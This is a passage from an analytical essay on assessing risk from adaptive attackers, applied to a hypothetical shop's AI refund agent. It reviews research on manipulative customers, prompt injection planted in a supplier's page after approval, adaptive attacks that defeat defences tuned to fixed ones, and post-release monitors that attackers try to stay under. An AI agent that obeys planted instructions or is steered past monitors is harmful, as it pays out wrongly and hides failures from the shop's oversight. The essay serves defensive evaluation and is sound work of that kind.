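Ladkin's example of the quarrelling lover is consistent with this view, because an analyst can be uncertain about a quarrel just as they can about a hairline crack. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement either. A shop that spends nine tenths of its testing budget on honest mistakes is already acting as if manipulation were unlikely or would do little harm.

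### Attackers who learn before they choose

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, grant that this logic seems impeccable for someone deciding alone, but deny that it applies to an opponent who does research and may know what the defender has concluded.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too hard, and carries out the third. Brown and Cox call such an estimate self-defeating, because the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't know what will work might choose the attack rated most likely to succeed in the defender's analysis. The experts' prediction then comes true even if they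 ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the analysis secret isn't enough to prevent this, as Brown and Cox's main example shows. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, but not both. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can either prepare for one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or prepare for both, cutting the deaths from whichever one is used to 200,000.

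A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker goes ahead with it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender protects only against B;
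- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender splits the budget.

The defender had the correct probability of success for each plan but still chose the worse defence, because they treated the attacker's choice as settled before the attacker had done the research.

Research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice between A and B. If the results could only put B's chance of success at 40% or 80%, and A's at 25% or 35%, the attacker would pick B whatever the result. The defender would then be right to protect only against B.

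### Choosing without the attacker's probabilities

When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender does know. They call this list an uncertainty set. The defender calculates the expected loss of each possible defence under every entry in the set, then chooses the defence whose largest expected loss is smallest. If the set has only one entry, this is the same as ordinary expected-loss analysis.

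The table shows the expected number of deaths for each of the three entries in their example, assuming that one plan's success is independent of the other's.

| What the attacker can find out | What the attacker does | Defend only B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | Always B | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | B 60%, A 40% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either will work | A 30%, B 42%, no attack 28% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

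In the last row, the attacker prefers A if both plans would work. The largest expected loss is 342,000 deaths if the defender protects only against B and 144,000 if the defender splits the budget, so splitting is the better choice under the rule. Defending only against A would be far worse than either. However, splitting results in an extra 60,000 deaths if the attacker turns out to have no way of learning anything.

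Someone who trusts probabilities would ask how likely each row is. If only the first two rows were possible, an analyst who was more than 37.5% sure that the attacker could learn nothing would protect only against B, while Brown and Cox's rule would still split the budget. Which one the defender should follow depends on how good the evidence is that the probability exceeds 37.5%. But under the rule, a single far-fetched row with a huge loss can determine the whole decision, so the defender still has to judge which rows to leave out.

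Brown and Cox also write that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, because a well-informed attacker sometimes gives up. The attacker does attack less often, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so without any defence the expected number of deaths would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attacker could learn nothing.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The formula that Ezell and colleagues use has been common in American homeland security, usually shortened to "threat × vulnerability × consequence". CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection* describes one method based on it, for infrastructure owners to assess their sites against 41 reference scenarios. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined that method and objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms.

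Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate underestimates losses when the two rise together. Suppose that every second month, customers share a wording that gets the refund agent to grant wrongful refunds. In those months they make 2,000 attempts, and 30% succeed. In the other months they make 20 attempts, and 1% succeed. The shop pays about 300 wrongful refunds a month on average, but multiplying the average number of attempts, 1,010, by the average of the two success rates, 15.5%, gives only 157. An analyst who used that figure would wrongly rank this weakness below one that attracts a steady 1,000 attempts a month with a 20% success rate, which leads to 200 wrongful refunds a month.

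The analyst could get the right total by averaging the success rate over attempts instead of months, which gives 29.7%. But that figure depends on when people choose to attack as well as on the agent. Brown and Cox similarly point out that an attacker who waits for a day when success is nearly certain will succeed more often than an impatient one, even against identical defences. Cox lists this kind of ambiguity among the formula's faults, along with the fact that the risks it produces can't simply be added up.

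The National Research Council agreed in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) that simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence fails when an intelligent adversary looks for targets that are both vulnerable and valuable. Analysts then need a joint probability for all three terms, which is much harder to estimate. The council still considered the three terms generally suitable for organising information. It found the department's methods for natural disasters adequate for supporting decisions, but not its other methods, because their validity and reliability were untested.

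Cox proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that gives the best result after that response.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, replied that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account when they estimate the probability of an attack. In the same issue of the journal, Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take into account what they don't know. They referred back to an invented record of past attacks, of which the defender sees only the first row:

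| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with B, but A looks more dangerous in the first row only because nearly all the elite attackers have used it so far. A defender who relied on that row would strengthen the defences against A. If everyone who used A then switched to B and succeeded at their group's usual rate with B, about 919 of those 1,100 attacks would succeed instead of 505, so the defender would have made things worse even though the data was accurate.

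This argument rebuts the claim that analysts already allow for what terrorists know, but it is a weaker objection to using probability at all. An analyst who suspected a hidden difference in skill could give that possibility a weight and include it in the estimate. If nobody suspects the difference, Brown and Cox's remedy doesn't help either, because nobody will put that difference in the uncertainty set.

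Ezell and Collins also complained that nobody had proved that methods based on toy examples would work for real terrorism risk. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample, however small, is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula ranks real targets wrongly.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict what adversaries will do. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting for their claim that expert probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. The reply cited a crisis-warning system funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox then quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models relying heavily on past values came close to those standards, but that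 a model using only past values would miss every new conflict. A shop that predicts tomorrow's manipulation from today's could similarly be right on nearly every day but miss the day when somebody posts a new manipulative wording.

### Deriving attack rates from attackers' decisions

Some analysts derive the probability of an attack from their beliefs about the attacker instead of guessing it directly. In this method, called adversarial risk analysis, they state what they believe about the opponent's goals, capabilities and reasoning (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, 2020). Game theory also models opponents, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) notes that critics object to its assumption of common knowledge. Banks and colleagues add that people often don't act as game theory prescribes.

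Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, apply the method to a simplified version of a real Spanish company that manages documents. They treat fire as a chance event and use fire-brigade records, which give a probability of about 2% a year. The company also has a competitor who might flood its website with traffic to put it out of action and win its customers. There is no record of how often this competitor attacks, so the researchers simulate the decision:

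1. They choose a level of protection, which the competitor can observe.
2. They draw the competitor's beliefs and appetite for risk at random from plausible ranges, because the company doesn't know them.
3. They work out how many attacks, from 0 to 30, would suit that competitor best. Each attack costs about 800 euros and carries a small risk of detection, which would cost about 2.4 million.
4. They repeat this 1,000 times. The share of simulated competitors who choose a given number of attacks is the probability of that number.

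Without protection, every simulated competitor attacked at least 18 times. With medium protection, each attacked between 1 and 30 times. With the strongest protection, none attacked. The probability of an attack therefore depends on which defence the company buys, whereas the chance of a fire starting does not.

An attack on the unprotected company is certain partly because the researchers assumed that all 1,000 simulated competitors are willing to break the law and enjoy taking risks. If they had thought it 90% likely that the real competitor was honest, the probability of an attack would have been at most 10%. Analysts still have to make such judgements, though the method makes them visible. The choice of method also affects the results. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied both approaches to screening shipping containers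 for radioactive material and reported significant differences in assumptions and results.

In *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*, Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues wanted attack frequencies that a company could use alongside its ordinary safety figures. They built on FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that separates the frequency of threatening events from the chance that one causes a loss. For example, if four storms are expected in ten years, half of them do damage, and each damaging storm costs 1,000 euros, the risk is 200 euros a year.

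Attackers choose their targets, unlike storms, so Pieters and colleagues replaced the fixed frequency with a model of the attacker. In one version, the attacker acquires resources at a steady rate and saves them, because a better-prepared attack is more likely to succeed. Waiting longer also means attacking less often, so there is a best time to strike. In their example, a system has two components, and losing either costs 1,000 euros. The attacker does best by attacking the second component every 1.52 months, with a 62% chance of success, which causes an average loss of 406 euros a month.

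If the defender now makes the second component impossible to break, then under the same formulas the attacker switches to the first component and attacks it every 1.26 months with a 44% chance of success. Attacks become more frequent, and they still cost the defender 346 euros a month. The repair therefore saves only 60 euros a month, not the full 406 that an analyst who treated attacks like storms would expect.

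Pieters and colleagues consider a terrorist who wants to do damage, knows the system perfectly and never moves on to a different one. A customer who wants refunds differs in all these respects. They list attackers who want money as an open problem, partly because such attackers can spend what they gain on further attacks. Another is that attackers may need fewer resources as they gain practice.

### What a log of attempts can measure

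The shop will soon have a large record of attempted attacks, which analysts of terrorism usually lack. "The probability of an attack" can refer to three different quantities, and the log is more informative about some of them than others.

One probability is the chance that somebody attacks. Suppose staff find 300 attempts at manipulation among a month's 100,000 conversations. That is a real frequency, though staff have probably missed some attempts, and it is a reasonable forecast for next week if nothing changes. It becomes a poor forecast after someone posts a wording for an attack or the shop changes its defences, as Ladkin would expect, and Brown and Cox would too. For planted text, the log may contain no attempts until the day an outsider places some.

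Pieters and colleagues suggest that such records are better used to estimate the attackers' effort, on the assumption that the effort, not the frequency, stays the same. At five minutes each, 300 attempts a month take 25 hours of customers' time. The shop can then ask where those 25 hours would go if it made refunds harder to get but left store credit as it was. The answer is still uncertain, because customers who stop making money may stop trying.

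Another quantity is the probability that an attack of a given strength succeeds. If 6 of the 300 attempts worked, the logged success rate is 2%, but that is an average over whoever happened to try. It could hide a few experts who nearly always succeed, just as the defender's record in Brown and Cox's example hid the elite attackers. Testers can measure this probability more directly by fixing the method and the effort. Ladkin's objection doesn't apply to the result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Pieters and colleagues likewise think that penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system, could show how success depends on resources. They don't think such tests suit the study of which attacks real attackers would choose, because testers try many scenarios and have no incentive to pick the best one.

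The third quantity is the probability that a known exploit is reused. This depends on people, but testers can measure how often each use succeeds by replaying the exploit, without a theory of attackers. If a wording works in 30 of 100 replays, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 40%, provided that the runs are independent and the agent hasn't changed. How many people will use the wording is a social fact of the kind Ladkin describes, and the shop has almost nothing to base a number on before someone posts it. After that, the log quickly provides data. If there are 10 uses on the first day, 20 on the second and 40 on the third, an analyst in the tradition of Ezell and colleagues can revise the estimate every morning, and should expect more than the daily average of 23 because use is rising.

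The shop often doesn't need that forecast. Each use of the wording costs it 0.3 × 200 = 60 euros on average, so a 1,000-euro repair pays for itself after 17 uses. The shop should make the repair whether it expects 40 more uses or 2,000. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value when it can't change the decision. Here, a better estimate of the number of uses would matter only if the true number might be below 17.

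## What a test before release can show about an adapting attacker

The shop could try to repair its test by adding attacks. Testers would mix manipulative conversations with honest ones, count all the failures together, and approve the refund agent if the combined failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The shop would keep its single limit, and the test would now include dishonest customers.

The result then depends on how many attacks the testers add. Suppose the agent fails in 1 of 20,000 honest conversations and in 2% of the attacks. If 1 test conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the combined rate is 0.7 in 10,000 and the agent passes the test. If 1 in 100 is an attack, the rate is 2.5 in 10,000 and the same agent fails the test. The shop can't look up the right share, because the number of attackers isn't fixed.

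Relying on the repair also means assuming that attackers won't adapt to it. After the test, the developers fix the weaknesses behind the successful attacks, and the agent passes once the test attacks no longer work. The fixes are worth making, but attackers who see the old attacks fail will try others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption that attackers won't adapt the "oblivious adversary assumption" and finds it in most security evaluations of agents.

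*The Attacker Moves Second* showed that testing only against fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed ones. That figure comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so it probably overstates the average success rate.

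Honest conversations also need a separate test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, this replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave predicted it only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. If the shop mixes attacks into its test of honest conversations, it may therefore lose a fairly good forecast of ordinary failures without gaining a forecast of attacks.

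The replay's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay didn't match the conditions of real use closely enough. The replay also doesn't fully capture how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns, which a manipulative customer relies on.

### Forecasting from near misses

Even a test without failures contains some information about rare ones, because some inputs come closer to producing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast the highest elicitation probability that a model will meet in use. Their method has five steps:

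1. Draw test inputs at random from the population that the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each input, for example by running it many times.
3. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q).
4. Take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of test inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

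The arithmetic can be shown with two points instead of ten. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 conversations. One in 100 has an elicitation probability, q, of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. This tenfold step in rarity reduces −ln q by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter at each of the next two tenfold steps, it reaches 3.89. The forecast is then that the worst of 100,000 conversations would produce a wrongful refund about 2% of the time, even if the test produced none.

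Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. In most of these experiments, they calculated the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than running each request many times. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

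A factor of ten is a wide margin for a risk owner. If the forecast is 2%, the true value could be 0.2% or 20%, so an attacker who had that conversation might need about 350 tries, or only three, for an even chance of success. More than a quarter of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten. The method can still show, as a useful warning, that failures are likely to appear as traffic grows even if none have appeared so far.

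### Measuring small probabilities with fewer runs

For the second step, the shop would have to run a single conversation tens of thousands of times to measure an elicitation probability of 0.01% by repetition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and weights each harmful answer by its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the real model would give a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

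To measure how much wording matters, they also had another model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who repeated only the original wording 100,000 times would probably have seen no failure, while a person who tried the 25 rewordings would have had a good chance of seeing one.

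The method requires access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a commercial model can't use it, though the model's developer could. Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models on single questions, not agents in long conversations. They also forecast the risk from new requests, but those requests were a random part of the same collection.

### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of input

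All these forecasts require test inputs that resemble the inputs in use, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They studied attackers who don't adapt, and forecast deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when a rare and dangerous kind of input is missing from the test. If 1 conversation in 20,000 contains such an input, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing none, while 100,000 live conversations contain about five. When the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the other conversations, and the forecast is too low.

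This also seems to happen with natural inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the test included only the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and the deployment included only the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A shop that tests its agent on honest conversations and then deploys it where some are manipulative faces a similar problem.

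Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two populations can be almost identical on average and still differ enormously in their worst inputs if the deployment is large enough. A few manipulative customers among 100,000 would hardly change the shop's average conversation, so a check that live traffic still resembles the test traffic could pass even when the forecast was badly wrong. Retraining the model until the forecast fit greatly reduced the error. But when the inputs in deployment differed from those in the test, the retraining needed samples from deployment, which can't be collected for attacks that don't exist yet.

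Testers can instead draw their sample from an attacker. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make n attempts at each attack goal and forecast the success rate at a larger number N:

success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

The number α, estimated from the test, is smaller when more goals are very hard to achieve. If attackers achieve 40% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.2, they should achieve about 62% within 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge, forecasts from 100 attempts differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points, partly because it treated every goal not achieved within 100 attempts as impossible.

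This is good evidence of how much persistence helps one particular attacker. But Feng and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, so their attacker learns nothing from a failure. They also warn that the fitted numbers may change with the set of goals. The same forecast, made before Gray Swan strengthened its automated attacker, would have been of little use for predicting how well the stronger version would do.

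### An attacker who waits for approval

The forecasts fail if the test contains the wrong inputs, so it is tempting to keep enlarging the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that for one kind of attacker, no amount of testing is enough. This attacker already has a way to interfere with the agent but leaves it unused during the test, so everything the testers observe is just as it would be without an attacker. Once approval is final, the attacker starts to interfere. Compared with an agent that nobody attacks, the expected number of extra failures is then

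extra failures ≥ H × (v − p) × (1 − g),

where

- H is the number of tasks the agent carries out after approval, with nobody checking;
- v is the chance of failure per task when the attacker interferes;
- p is the chance of failure per task when nobody interferes;
- g is the largest acceptable chance that the test rejects an agent that nobody is attacking.

The result holds because the attacked and unattacked agents look the same during the test, so the test must approve both with the same probability, which is at least 1 − g. After approval, each of the H tasks adds v − p expected failures.

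Suppose an outsider controls a supplier's page that the refund agent reads in 2% of conversations. The page is harmless while the shop tests the agent. After the launch, the outsider adds text that makes the agent send the refund to the wrong account 5% of the times it reads the page. That raises the chance of failure per conversation from p = 0.0001 to about v = 0.0011. With H = 100,000 conversations and g = 5%, the outsider causes on average at least 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 95 extra failures a month, while the shop had allowed for ten failures in all.

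The number of test runs doesn't appear in the formula. The shop could replace its 30,000 runs with 30 million and still face the same 95 extra failures, because the additional runs would only show more of the attacker's good behaviour. The shop could avoid the bound by rejecting every agent. Better defences help by bringing v closer to p. Testers can estimate v by writing their own attacks on the supplier's page, but they can't learn this way whether anyone is waiting to use one.

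Singh measured the effect on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent met the approval standard in all 48 separate tests. Singh then continued each test in two versions with the same four tasks, one with an attacker interfering and one without. The agent violated a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of 191 without it. The remaining task timed out. Even if it counts as a violation, the attacker caused an average of 1.98 extra violations per four tasks.

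The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, so the 50% rate doesn't describe current agents. The approval standard was also lenient, requiring only 9 to 16 tasks without a violation, but a stricter standard would have made the test longer without changing what the attacker did afterwards. The argument holds as long as v is above p, and current models still fail occasionally in the attack benchmarks.

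Keeping the approval date secret may not help much, and a shop can hardly hide the launch of a public refund chat. In a further experiment, Singh hid the moment of approval from an attacker controlled by a language model and gave it only unreliable hints. On average, the attacker put the chance that approval had already happened at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. That difference is less certain because some runs had no clear outcome, and if they are counted in the least favourable way, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

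### An attacker who starts after release

Most dishonest customers start searching only after the launch. A one-time test misses them because nobody has found the working wording yet, although the agent would already fail if someone used it. With an attacker who waits, by contrast, the danger is present during the test but hidden.

A better test before release can therefore give more protection against a customer who later searches for wording that makes the agent fail. Testers who search for that wording themselves may find it first, and the developers can then remove the weakness. If the testers find nothing, the shop has learned that the search is hard for people with their skill and time, but someone with more of either may still succeed later.

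The customer's chance of success can also rise after the test, once they have found a wording to reuse. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) explains that the attacker keeps learning about the defence, which usually isn't updated in response to attacks. In the paper's experiments, filters stopped a fixed attack almost completely, but roughly one attempt in three succeeded after the attacker adapted.

### Approval that the shop can withdraw

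Singh's bound depends on approval being final and on nobody checking the agent afterwards. If the shop keeps checking and can withdraw its approval, the bound no longer applies. Singh proposes a monitor that compares the agent's record in use with a reference failure rate, p0. After t tasks with K failures, the evidence that the true failure rate is some higher value r is

(r / p0)^K × ((1 − r) / (1 − p0))^(t − K).

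The monitor averages this over many values of r between p0 and 1, and stops the agent permanently when the average reaches 20. If the agent's chance of failure never rises above p0, the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the shop checks after every task, although checking that often would weaken the guarantee from the rule of three.

Singh tested the monitor in 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, with p0 set at 5%. The attacker knew the rule and could see the current average. There were 12.00 violations per deployment without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The monitor stopped the agent in 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no false alarms in 48 other deployments without an attack. A monitor that looked for only one failure rate, 50%, allowed 4.71 violations per deployment.

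Much of this improvement came from stopping early, which cut the average number of tasks carried out from 24 to 12.21. At the old rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The rest were avoided because the attacker held back to delay the alarm. For the refund agent, each conversation after the stop would go to an employee or wait.

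The shop can apply the same rule to the outsider with the supplier's page. With p0 at 1 in 10,000 and a period of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would typically stop the agent at the seventh failure, after about 6,400 conversations, or two days. If the outsider first waits until the agent has handled 50,000 conversations with five failures, the long good record makes the monitor slower to react, and it needs about 18 more failures, which take roughly five days. The shop could restart the count every week, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

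These figures hold only if the shop notices every failure at once. The shop may not learn of a refund sent to the wrong account until the customer complains, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. The monitor also helps little when a single failure does lasting harm, as with the customer list. Even when failures repeat, it needs time to work. Singh applied the rule to recorded attacks only four tasks long and found that it would have prevented 0.44 of 2.00 violations.

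Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to estimate elicitation probabilities while the agent is in use, so that the shop can react before the first failure. The shop could rerun a sample of each day's conversations many times in a copy of the system that can't pay out money. If the highest elicitation probability climbs from 0.1% to 5% within a week, customers may be getting close to a wording that makes the agent fail, and the shop can act before its accounts show a loss. This also reduces the problem of mismatched inputs, because the sample comes from current traffic.

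A test before release can show how often a particular version of the agent fails on a stated population of inputs. It can also show that particular attacks no longer work on that version, and how often testers with a stated amount of time, skill and access succeeded. These results describe the agent only up to the day of the test and don't limit what a person will do after learning that it is live, so the approval has to depend on what happens after release as well as on the test.

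Singh points out that NIST's framework for managing AI risk calls for monitoring after release, including plans for taking a system out of service, and that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under that law, so the shop would have to set its own rule. It should decide before launch which result ends the approval, who can switch the agent off, and what new test the agent must pass before it returns. If only a monthly meeting of managers can withdraw the approval, H in Singh's formula can still reach 100,000 conversations.

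## Setting targets by attacker effort

The shop could set a target for the effort to breach the refund agent, because a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 doesn't show when the agent is ready for manipulative customers. The effort to breach is the time, skill, money and access that an attacker uses before the first success. The shop would launch the agent only if skilled people had attacked it for a stated time without getting a refund they weren't owed.

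### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers measure how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues argued in 1993 that this time means little when failure requires an attacker, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which reflects money, hours, experience and ability. Effort also covers attacks in which time hardly matters, such as bribery, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

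The effort up to the next breach, E, varies from one attacker to another, so they treat it as a random quantity. The chance that the system resists an attack of effort e is

R(e) = P(E > e).

If R(40 hours) is 90%, nine out of ten attackers who each spend 40 hours on the refund agent get nothing. Governments at the time graded computer systems by the safeguards in their design, and nobody could infer from a higher grade that a system would resist attacks better in use.

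A shop would rather know the chance of a breach per month, but that also depends on how much effort attackers spend in a month. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately leave out this rate of effort because it is hard to observe and differs between settings. They also find it more natural to describe a system by what it withstands than by an average over everyone who might attack it.

Suppose a first breach of the refund agent takes 100 hours of effort on average. Customers spent about 25 hours a month on the attempts in the shop's log, so the shop can expect a first breach after about four months. If a popular video raises the total to 250 hours a month, the expected wait falls to twelve days. The agent still takes an average of 100 hours to breach, so the shop has to revise only its estimate of how much effort people put in each month. It can therefore set a target for the agent in hours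 of effort without settling whether a deliberate attack has a probability.

It is less clear how R(e) falls as effort grows. If every further hour has the same chance of success, then R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the mean effort to breach. Littlewood and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the chance stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should make later hours less productive, but they also learn from their failures, which should have the opposite effect. The two effects might roughly cancel out. Some attackers may also be unable to breach some systems, however long they try.

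### The intrusion experiments

These questions need experiments, and the researchers proposed recruiting people to attack a real system and recording what they did. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) described a pilot experiment to test whether collecting such data was feasible. A 1995 chapter by Littlewood and colleagues describes two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

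In *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen called this work far from completed. They thought attacking involves too much planning and strategic reasoning for a simple time variable to describe, so they modelled the behaviour of the attacked system instead.

Jonsson and Olovsson reported a more encouraging result in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997). Their data suggested that attackers rarely succeed while they are learning, succeed much more often once they move on to standard attacks, and rarely succeed again when they have to invent attacks. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted the formula that assumes a constant chance of a breach per hour. If the refund agent's attackers behave similarly, a test that ends during that phase gives little evidence about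 attacks that nobody has invented yet.

*Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed nearly three decades of attempts to measure security and concluded that researchers had rarely validated their methods against empirical data. This is a serious objection to calculating next year's chance of a breach from a model, but a weaker one to reporting that five experts each spent 40 hours attacking an agent and failed, because that is an observation.

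### How standards grade attackers

Certifiers have graded attacks for decades without an agreed theory of effort. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, evaluators give each attack points for what the attacker needs to carry it out. The table shows the points in the 2017 edition of the evaluation method.

| What the attack needs | Points |
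|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

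An attack with fewer than 10 points needs only a "Basic" attacker. An attack with 10 to 13 points needs an "Enhanced-Basic" attacker, one with 14 to 19 needs a "Moderate" attacker, and one with 20 to 24 needs a "High" attacker. An attack with 25 points or more is beyond a "High" attacker.

An attack scores 0 if a customer with no special skill finds a working wording in six hours. It scores 7 if an expert needs 40 hours, with one point for the week and six for the expertise. Both scores are in the lowest band. If even an expert needed a month, the attack would score 10, and the agent would barely count as resistant to a Basic attacker. A target of 40 expert hours is therefore modest by the standards of certified hardware. A public chat is unlikely to do well on this scale because anyone can reach it with an ordinary phone.

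Carmakers use nearly the same points. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, rates an attack's feasibility as high at 0 to 13 points, medium at 14 to 19, low at 20 to 24 and very low at 25 or more. Analysts combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value. Both attacks on the refund agent would have high feasibility, so their risk values would depend on their impact.

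IEC 62443, the series of standards on industrial control systems, defines security levels by describing the attacker. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attacks by sophisticated means, with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers similar attacks with extensive resources and high motivation. A customer who copies wording from a video belongs at level 2. Testers can't tell from these descriptions when to stop, as they could from a target set in hours.

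Nuclear regulators specify in advance the attackers that a plant's protection must defeat. This specification is called the "design basis threat". The American version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider, though the details are secret. The American regulator also stages a mock attack on each power plant at least once every three years. The plant's operator must be able to defeat such an assault but doesn't have to estimate how likely it is.

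The shop could define its own design basis attacker, such as a customer with a real account, a genuine order, an AI model to help with the wording and all the public information about the agent, but no help from staff. The risk owner would then know which attackers the test had left out.

### Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

AI developers have no agreed scale for attacks on their models. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. But testers have begun to measure how much effort an attack takes. Most of their figures concern jailbreaks, which get a model to help with requests its developer trained it to refuse.

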